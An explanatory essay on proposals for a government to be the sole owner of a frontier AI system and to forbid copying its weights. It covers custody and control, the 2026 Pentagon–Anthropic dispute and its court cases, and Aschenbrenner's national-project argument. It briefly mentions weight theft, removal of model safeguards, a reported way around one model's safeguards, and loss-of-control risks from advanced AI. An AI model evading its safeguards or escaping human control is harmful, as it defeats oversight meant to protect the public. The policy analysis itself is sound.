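# Should a government be the sole owner of a powerful AI system, and should copying it be forbidden?

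## What exactly is being proposed?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached so far, together with the software that makes it usable. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok are the usual examples, and American companies own all four. Some people regard such systems as too dangerous, or too valuable, to leave in private hands. One remedy is to place the most powerful system with a state and to keep it there. In its full form this remedy has four parts:

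- A government is the only owner of the system.
- No company holds it, even as a contractor or as the operator of the servers.
- Foreign governments and political parties have no access to it.
- Nobody ever duplicates its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

Different people support different parts of this proposal, and no well-known plan contains all four. Someone who distrusts technology companies may want public ownership but have no objection to copies. Another person may want copying banned for fear of terrorists, and not care who owns the system.

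### Weights, training and running

A model of this kind is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the model processes an enormous body of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stage of training as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Further training then fits the raw model for particular kinds of work. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the cost of keeping up with the leaders grows by a factor of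 2 to 3.5 each year. Three years of such growth would multiply the cost by 8 to 43.

Running the finished model, called inference, is separate from training it. An operator loads the weights into the memory of a set of chips, which use them to compute an answer to each user's request. This does not change the weights. Each running copy is called an instance, and a company with millions of customers needs many instances at once.

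Training an AI system produces a file of numbers called weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external disk and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under forty minutes. Finding the right numbers is expensive, but copying them costs almost nothing. A copy is exactly as good as the original, and because the original stays where it was, the owner may not notice that someone has taken a copy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts weights with nuclear capability, noting that weights can spread around the world within hours.

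However, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that anyone who copies a frontier model's weights also needs many chips to run it. They note that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to build and run frontier systems. A rival state or a large company would gain a great deal from a stolen frontier model, while a thief with a laptop would gain little.

Most leading developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. According to a 2024 report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, anyone who downloads published weights can alter the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can neither monitor this nor revoke access. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent,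 a file-sharing protocol in which no single party controls distribution. NTIA acknowledges that a very large model is somewhat easier to police after release than a small one, because it tends to run in commercial data centres, which can be subject to legal orders. But restrictions work best on models whose weights are not yet in circulation, so a ban on copying has to be in force from the beginning.

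### What the four parts would require

Each part of the proposal leaves choices open, most clearly the copying ban. Taken literally, the ban would stop the state from keeping a backup or even running the system, because loading weights into chips copies them. A workable version must allow copies only inside the state's own facilities. It must also define what counts as a copy. Engineers routinely compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, remove some of its weights, or merge it with another model, and each operation produces a new file with much of the original's ability. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, copies no weights. The rule against outside access helps here, because distilling a model requires access to its answers.

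The strict reading, under which no company may hold the system, goes further than state ownership. A government could own the weights and still pay a cloud provider to store them or the original developer to operate them. The strict reading rules out both, so the state would need its own data centres and engineers. If it acquired only a model, it would also have to build the rest of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes, for example, the model GPT-5 from ChatGPT, the system that OpenAI builds around several models by adding filters, web access and a chat interface.

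An outsider's access to a system may also range from asking it questions, to adjusting it through an API, to holding its weights. The proposal would deny foreign governments and political parties all three, although a rule against stealing weights would need to deny them only the last.

A system does not stay at the frontier for long, so a government that bought today's best model and stopped there would soon own a second-rate one. To remain the sole owner of the most powerful system, the state would have to train its successors or take them from whoever trains them.

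### Ownership, custody and control

Ownership, custody, and control are easy to confuse in this debate. Ownership is legal title, custody is physical possession of the weights, and control is the power to decide who uses the system, for what, and whether the weights are released publicly. A car's owner normally has all three, but with a frontier model different parties often hold them, partly because AI companies rely on a few cloud providers for the computers that train and run their models.

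A dispute in June 2026 shows the separation. Anthropic owned two models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The German broadcaster DW reported that the department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, after Anthropic accepted security conditions.

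Anthropic owned the models throughout. The company and the cloud firms that hosted the models had custody of them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) cites public reporting that one of those firms, Amazon Web Services, had alerted officials to a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. For those weeks, the Commerce Department controlled who could use the models, although it had not bought or seized anything.

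However, the order only let the government forbid use. It did not give officials the weights, a staff able to run them, or a say in what Anthropic would train next. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic had clashed over the military's own use of the company's models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected to a supplier setting such limits. The power to forbid is enough for a government that only wants to stop others from using a system, but a government that wants to use one against its maker's wishes needs custody of it or a contract it can enforce.

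### A scale of state involvement

Between ordinary regulation and the full proposal lie several other arrangements. The table sets them out by who has title, custody and control.

| Arrangement | Title to the weights | Custody | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Company | Company and its cloud providers | Company, within the law |
| Minority state shareholding | Company, with the state as one shareholder | Company and its cloud providers | Company; the state has a say only if its shares carry votes |
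| Soft nationalization | Company | Company and its cloud providers, with some copies in secure government facilities | Divided: the state decides on release and on sensitive uses |
| State-owned company that sells access | State, through its company | The state's company | State; customers receive answers but not weights |
| Public model open to all | State or another public body | Anyone who downloads it | Nobody, once the weights are out |
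| Sole state ownership, no copies | State | State | State |

The rows run roughly from less state involvement to more, but control does not rise steadily with ownership. A government that publishes its model has paid for all of it but has no control over it once it is public. Shares can also give a government a financial claim without any power over the company. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) recommends small, non-voting stakes of the sort that OpenAI has reportedly discussed with Washington, held in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate and buy AI. He warns that a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once may go easy on the company it partly owns.

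Soft nationalization, by contrast, gives the state control without ownership. The term came into use in 2024, along with an argument that a full takeover of the American AI companies was unlikely. According to this argument, the US government wants military and technological superiority, not an AI business, and it has ways to control the companies without buying them. It can require reporting, government-approved board members and security clearances for staff, vet customers, ban particular uses, allocate computing power, and classify research. Officials can apply these measures lightly or heavily, and can combine them. As their worries grow, they will tighten the measures until they have the control they need, and they will turn to outright ownership only as a last resort. A takeover would mean compensating or fighting some of the largest corporations in the world, several of them worth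 more than a trillion dollars, which have planned their whole business around AI. It would also go against a long American preference for private competition.

Critics of this forecast doubted that cost, litigation and ideology would remain serious obstacles. These weigh heavily while AI looks like a normal industry, but officials would probably find the money and the legal authority if they came to believe that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work) was close and that its makers might lose control of it. Defenders answered that even then ownership would add little, because a government can get the control it wants without it. The events of June 2026 support this answer for the power to forbid, but they are weaker evidence about the power to direct a company's work, which a government might want more in a real emergency.

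The Cairo Review, writing with those events in mind, makes much the same forecast. It expects Washington to demand information about new models first, then require permission for training runs and releases, and then draw the companies into classified work with priority access to chips and power. The government would seriously consider formal seizure only if it found these measures inadequate, or after a crisis. On this account, soft nationalization has already begun, but who has authority over a release is still unsettled. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* draws a similar conclusion from older technologies, arguing that governments end up controlling a technology's strategic uses rather than owning the underlying science.

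### Who supports which parts

The bluntest demand for public ownership is *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, in which the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with a few untrustworthy "oligarchs". His argument is a reason to take the system away from companies, but it does not by itself settle whether the public or anyone else should be able to use it. Others who want a public share in AI want broad access. Kalash would have companies, in return for public support, provide cheap computing to universities and start-ups and AI tools to schools and hospitals, and he warns against making the state a "gatekeeper". If the state let no one else use its model, that would defeat most of this purpose.

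Adam Thierer rejects both public ownership and central control. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing wealth.

Many supporters of secrecy accept private ownership. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and to organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review predicts that the American system will settle on something like the defence industry, with private firms, staff with security clearances, and government priority in a crisis. Such an arrangement could keep weights closely guarded without transferring ownership.

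Other plans would merge the competing developers into a centralized project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and private companies, which would eventually carry out most of the largest training runs. The number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one, and the paper predicts better protection against espionage than companies now provide. Outside developers could still build on the project's models. The paper therefore accepts much of the case for secrecy but rejects both sole ownership and the exclusion of foreign governments.

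The full proposal most closely resembles the "US National Project" described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. In this scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI, keeps the capability from spreading and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher base it on ideas of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They judge that the risk of misuse by malicious outsiders would be low under the national project, but high if private development continued under light regulation. They judge the national project's risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of a lasting bad regime to be high. They also list an authoritarian seizure of power among its dangers,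 which the exclusion of political parties is meant to address. They advise against the project and would prefer an international capacity to halt frontier development altogether.

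## Why should no single company hold it?

Opponents of private control give four main reasons why no single company should hold a powerful AI system. Voters did not choose the company's leaders and cannot remove them. Profit and rivalry push a company to release its models early. A company could deny a state access to a system the state has come to depend on. Its leaders could also use the system to gain power for themselves. These reasons do not by themselves show that a state should hold the system instead.

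### Leaders whom nobody elected

A company that holds a frontier system decides who may use it, for what, and when the next version comes out. These choices affect many people who never dealt with the company. The argument is that in a democracy, people who make decisions this large should answer to those affected. A chief executive answers to a board and to shareholders, whose votes usually depend on how many shares they own. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. The listing let far more people buy shares, but it gave voters no say in the company.

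The technology analyst Ben Thompson applies this argument to Anthropic's Dario Amodei in *Anthropic and Alignment*, a March 2026 essay on Stratechery. Thompson objects that Amodei, whom nobody elected, wants to decide how the American military may use AI. He also quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, who asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military.

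The democratic argument against a company controlling powerful AI is much stronger when the company imposes something on others than when it refuses to do something. If a supplier won't sell a tool for surveillance, the government is free to buy one elsewhere, and the public has lost no power. Wiblin, who defends Anthropic against the charge of being anti-democratic, thinks the charge rests on an abstract principle that sounds better than it is. But a company that releases a dangerous model exposes people to a risk they never accepted. Even then, the legislators whom voters elect can regulate releases without the government owning the model.

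Companies try to shape those laws too. Ackerman attacks a draft bill promoted by Anthropic. By his account, it would let regulators step in only if a model threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He reads these thresholds as permission to cause any lesser harm, which is a hostile reading, because a threshold for blocking a release need not excuse smaller harms. But it is fair to ask why a developer should propose the thresholds.

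### Profit and rivalry

Frontier models are expensive to build and soon outdated, so a company that delays a release for more testing loses sales to its rivals. If the model is faulty, much of the harm would fall on other people. As a hypothetical example, suppose three months of testing would cost a company $2 billion and remove a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion in damage. The testing would prevent $10 billion in expected damage, so it is worth the money. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, so it loses less by releasing the model immediately. Even managers who want to wait may fear that a less careful competitor will take their customers.

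Some people inside the companies are alarmed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ackerman reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who stayed, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. These judgements are about where the whole industry is heading, and they do not show that any particular model was released too soon.

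Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed. It gave up sales by withholding Mythos from the general public, but it also released Fable 5, whose safeguards US officials came to doubt in June. The Cairo Review notes that the officials published no evidence and that Anthropic called the problem limited, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Since November the company's managers have also had a share price to watch. The shares sold for $83, closed the first day at $97.17 and stood near $88 the next morning, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A long delay to an important model would probably lower the price within hours.

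The best reply is that this argument is mostly about rivalry. A company without competitors could wait without falling behind, and a state racing another state might face the same pressure to hurry. A law that made every developer test for three months would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, at least among the companies it covered.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The third argument, that a company could refuse a state something it needs, had a real test in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The military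 used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded two uses:

- mass surveillance of Americans
- lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no human in the decision

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he objected that the law had not kept up with AI. In a public statement that Stratechery reproduces, he pointed out that the government may buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could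 assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems if it preferred another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label normally used for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

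Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also forbade the military's contractors and suppliers to do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Thompson observed that this would have been ruinous if enforced, because Anthropic rents its computers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are all military contractors. On the evening of 27 February, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply its models for classified work.

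### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in a preliminary ruling on 26 March and ruled most of the measures unlawful on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government, and that they had denied it a hearing beforehand. She also found the government's conduct contradictory, because Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

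The appeals court in Washington, D.C. was more sympathetic to the government. It considered the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and on 8 April declined to suspend that designation while the case went on. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes its reasoning, which weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might well have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law applies to what a company does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's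 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The split left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon work, and contractors may not use Claude in their own work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider. Its main complaint, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, was that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's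 Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases.

### Could a company really withhold it?

A company's refusal can endanger a state only if the state cannot do without the system and the company can withhold it. The dispute gives some evidence that both conditions hold, though less than either side claimed.

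Hegseth said he had other suppliers, and OpenAI stepped in within hours, but replacing Claude took longer. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. The military also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker repeats. A government can therefore replace a supplier eventually, but it may not be able to do so quickly enough in a crisis.

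The courts emphasized different facts about the company's power to withhold. Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, and the government had dropped its earlier claim that the company kept a back door into delivered models. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the appeals court majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that this would happen again.

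A company may have no control over a model it has already delivered and still decide how the next one will behave. A state that wants to avoid that influence needs a say in training, which buying finished weights would not give it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology is a risk even if the vendor means no harm. That risk is a sound reason to avoid depending on one supplier, but a weaker reason to punish a supplier that states its conditions openly.

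Thompson's own argument is harsher, and he distinguishes it from Luckey's appeal to democracy. He starts from the claim that international law binds states only as far as somebody can enforce it, so military strength decides what a state can do. For example, the United States can bomb Iran but does not dare bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasons that if AI matters as much as this comparison implies, a company that keeps the final say over its models is building a power base that could one day rival the American military, and no government will tolerate that. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys it or removes Amodei.

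This is a prediction about how states behave, not a reason to welcome the outcome. It also depends on AI becoming powerful enough to rival the military, and Thompson concedes that current models are not. Neither of his two outcomes requires state ownership. He would rather see the US government than Amodei hold such power, but he also thinks that openly published models are safer than a few closed ones. To deal with surveillance, he wants new laws and stronger oversight.

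Anthropic's defenders found the government's response more alarming than the refusal. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* objects that a label meant to defend against foreign spies would let the government destroy any domestic company whose contract terms it disliked. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) observe that the Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and chosen another company. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a defence bill before Congress in July would have barred officials from applying the label to a domestic company for declining contract terms.

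### Leaders who want power for themselves

The fourth argument assumes a system so capable that whoever directs it gains a decisive advantage in business, politics or war. A company's head could then use it for private purposes, and colleagues might find out too late or be unable to stop it.

OpenAI's founders had this worry about one another. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit structure, Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed terms would give Musk a path to absolute personal control of AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), even though Musk had said he did not want it. Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it a bad idea to design a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. He also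 asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how it related to his political goals. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Sutskever wrote while the founders were fighting over control, so his message is not a neutral assessment of anyone's character. It does show that people close to the work took the danger seriously years before the technology was powerful, and that Musk's colleagues resisted his bid for control. He did not get it, and he left OpenAI's board in 2018. Sutskever's remedy was a better structure for the company, which did not involve state ownership.

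A company also has no army or police, and it needs chips, electricity and data centres that a government can cut off. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 showed how strong this check is today. The check would weaken if officials noticed the danger too late, or if the company's leaders could use its system to evade them.

Public ownership might not keep company leaders away from the system. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, an advisory panel on future military technology, with Musk and Luckey among its leaders. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups sued over the panel's secrecy, and that on 23 November a judge ordered its records preserved. The suit is unresolved and the panel only gives advice, but it gives Luckey, an executive who had asked that spring whether corporate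 executives should regulate the military, a role in planning the military's future.

### Confiscation

Ackerman draws the most radical conclusion from these worries. In his column of 30 October, he argues that either the companies are building a machine that could kill everyone, as some of their own researchers fear, or they are exaggerating its power to inflate a financial bubble. Outsiders cannot tell which, and he considers the people in charge unfit to hold it in either case. He notes that OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman for being "not consistently candid". He also expects the technology to destroy office jobs on a large scale.

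Some readers took Ackerman's column as a call for a bailout, because a state that nationalizes a company normally pays for it. One told him about the huge sums France paid to industry for its nationalizations in the 1980s. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2 November 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and names the Defense Production Act as the law to use. Hegseth had threatened to use the same law, but to compel Anthropic to provide a service, which is a much smaller step than taking the company.

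Even a much milder plan faces constitutional objections. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would give the government votes and board seats. Huddleston and DeHaven, who write for the libertarian Cato Institute, cite the argument that this would probably violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Confiscating everything without compensation would be even harder to defend.

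Ackerman's dilemma also supports less than he wants it to. If the companies are exaggerating, the system he proposes to seize is not a weapon of mass destruction, and the natural remedy would be fraud and securities law. If the danger is real, the case for taking the system from its present owners is strong. But it would presumably pass to the same "Security State" in which he complains the industry is embedding itself, unless Congress created another public body to hold it.

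### From "no single company" to "the state"

Even if the four arguments show that no single company should hold the most powerful system, several arrangements would meet that requirement and keep AI privately owned.

Competition is one alternative to a single owner. If several companies have systems of similar strength, none has a decisive advantage, and one company's refusal to work with the government can't cripple the state, as OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon suggests. Competition also protects against backing the wrong company. Huddleston and DeHaven recall a 1998 headline announcing that Yahoo had won the search wars. But competition doesn't make company leaders answerable to voters, and it increases the pressure to release systems early. It also protects the public only while the leading companies stay close in capability, because Thompson's argument would apply fully to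 any company that pulled far ahead.

Binding regulation is better at holding companies accountable and keeping them from rushing. A legislature can decide which kinds of surveillance are lawful, require tests before release and make companies liable for the harm they cause. It can also oblige a supplier to serve the state in an emergency, subject to court review. This is difficult because officials must understand what a company is building, often before it is finished, and the company holds much of that knowledge.

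Outside evaluators can provide some oversight of a company that holds a powerful AI system. The Cairo Review describes a 2026 executive order that created a voluntary 30-day process through which developers can give the US government access to models before release. The order rejected a licensing scheme, so a company in a hurry can decline. Compulsory evaluation would be more useful, particularly if evaluators could also examine models still in training and delay a release. But evaluation would not help a state whose supplier refused to serve it.

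A government that fears such a refusal could keep a copy of the weights in its own data centre, under a contract that the supplier cannot revoke. This would address most of the third argument without transferring ownership, although the government would need to replace the copy regularly as better models appeared. A strict ban on copying would rule out this arrangement.

State ownership becomes more attractive if these arrangements all fail at once, for instance if one company had a decisive lead, no rival could replace it, and regulators could not follow what it was doing. Even then, a partnership of several governments or an independent public body could hold the system. The fourth argument would still apply to a state that held it alone, because a head of government could use the system for private ends just as the head of a company could.

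## Would a state be a safer and better owner?

People who want a state to own frontier AI give two main reasons. Some argue that it is a matter of national defence and that only a state can guard and command it properly. Others want AI to serve citizens instead of shareholders. Many people combine the two. Ackerman, for example, tells his readers that their lives and jobs depend on seizing the companies' systems. But the two reasons lead to different kinds of ownership, and only the first supports a ban on copying.

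### The security case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He mainly forecast that once officials understood how close superintelligence was, the US government would take charge of it in some form, as it had taken charge of the atomic bomb. But he also thought this was the only sane choice.

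Aschenbrenner's main reason was espionage. He argued that a private company probably cannot protect its weights once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. Adequate protection would mean vetting researchers thoroughly, monitoring them constantly, making them work in rooms built for classified material and limiting their freedom to leave. Soldiers or police would also have to guard the data centres. He thought this was almost reason enough on its own. If a rival steals the weights, American developers' caution no longer protects anyone, because the thief decides how cautiously to use them.

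He also wanted superintelligence to be under a proper chain of command. He expected it to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon, and he thought no company chief executive should direct it, just as none directs the nuclear arsenal. He pointed out that the American military could already seize power, but that laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long held it back. The AI companies' special arrangements for restraining their own leaders, by contrast, had failed the first time anyone tested them.

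On safety, Aschenbrenner argued that competing start-ups would rush through the most dangerous period, when AI systems begin to improve themselves, and that ordinary regulation would be too slow to stop them. He imagined officials with ambiguous safety test results deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen the weights and was racing ahead. They would have to decide within days, and he compared the task to fighting a war. The government project would also have to defend the country against new weapons and stop hostile states from building their own superintelligence.

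Most of this follows only if superintelligence is near and would decide wars. Critics also question the comparison with the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are sending AI policy in the wrong direction. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, doubts the comparison because a state can fence off a reactor and inspect a uranium plant, while AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread across many countries. He accepts that the comparison fits the few most capable models better than the rest of the industry, and those are the models Aschenbrenner had in mind.

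Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would be competent. He recalled that after Einstein's 1939 letter warned President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research money and received only $6,000. Leo Szilard, who had drafted the letter, believed that slow officials delayed the bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner still claimed that leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be worse.

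His project would not have met the full proposal's terms. He expected the government to work with AI companies much as it works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with developers and cloud providers. He noted that companies make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so companies would have a larger role under his plan than they have in nuclear weapons. He also wanted allied democracies to take part and expected companies to sell civilian versions once the danger had passed.

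*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) argues for a more modest version, in which the government builds and runs its own AI alongside private AI and regulates the private companies like public utilities. If a superintelligence appeared, Sitaraman and Pascal would prefer public employees to encounter it first. Those employees would probably work in a closed, classified facility, where the system would be easier to contain. They would also be under less commercial pressure to release it early, and the government has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets.

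Sitaraman and Pascal add that public employees are accountable through the president, Congress and the press. This fits badly with their argument for a classified facility, because reporters cannot easily scrutinize work they are not allowed to know about, and Congress may learn only what the project's managers choose to report. Aschenbrenner saw the same difficulty, noting that even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI project.

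### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre in 2026 or 2027, and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. As of early December 2026, this period has only just begun, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

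So far, however, the companies are moving away from a merger. On the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, Zvi reported in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released competing new models. Two weeks later, he described a joint warning from three federal security bodies about advances in code-breaking. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid change to stronger encryption, but they cooperated as separate organizations and each kept its own models.

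The forecast about theft is harder to judge. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. This claim is hard to check, because a penetrated laboratory may not know it, and one that does know has reasons to keep quiet. The strength of Chinese models proves little either way, because Chinese developers could have made similar discoveries themselves. *America's Superintelligence Project* also reports growing calls for government involvement, including a congressional commission on China's recommendation of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, but concedes that such a project would be hard to set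 up and secure.

*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), an informal assessment of Aschenbrenner's whole essay, graded three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly published models would fade away. Revenue also grew more slowly than Aschenbrenner had predicted. A comment on *How Did Leopold Do?* (2026) put the best annual rate in March 2026 at $60 billion, against the $100 billion he had forecast for mid-year, though the commenter thought this was not a bad miss. The mistake about open models matters more for the security case, because guarding the best American model gives the United States less of an advantage if anyone can download one that is nearly as good.

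### The public-benefit case

Khanna summarizes the case that two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, make for sharing AI profits with the public. They argue that decades of publicly funded research made today's models possible and that the public produced the data used to train them. The public should therefore receive part of the profits, perhaps as a regular payment to every citizen. A government can collect that share through taxes without running an AI system itself.

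The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders went further in August 2026. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Schneier and Sanders think investors could do so because a company has only a few months to earn back the cost of a model before a better one appears. The leading models also resemble one another, which keeps prices low, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind.

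They would divide each company into two parts:

- National laboratories would develop new models under the supervision of Congress.
- Public utilities would run the models, much as local utilities supply water or electricity. Ownership would be local or regional, service would be nationwide, and regulators would control how much the utilities charge.

Schneier and Sanders want the models to be open and transparent. The public laboratories would take no money from advertisers and train only on properly licensed data. By cooperating instead of competing, they could avoid several costly training runs that produce similar models. They would also stop pursuing AGI and concentrate on useful products.

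The condition Schneier and Sanders set for a takeover has not been met. Investors welcomed Anthropic's shares in November, though a few months of losses could change their minds. Schneier and Sanders's account of the industry's finances also creates a problem for their plan, because taxpayers would have to pay for each replacement model. They note that Congress already oversees about $200 billion of research and development, and they would limit training according to its cost and public benefit. That is reasonable for a laboratory meant to provide a useful service, but a state that wanted to own the most powerful system in the world could not limit its spending in this way.

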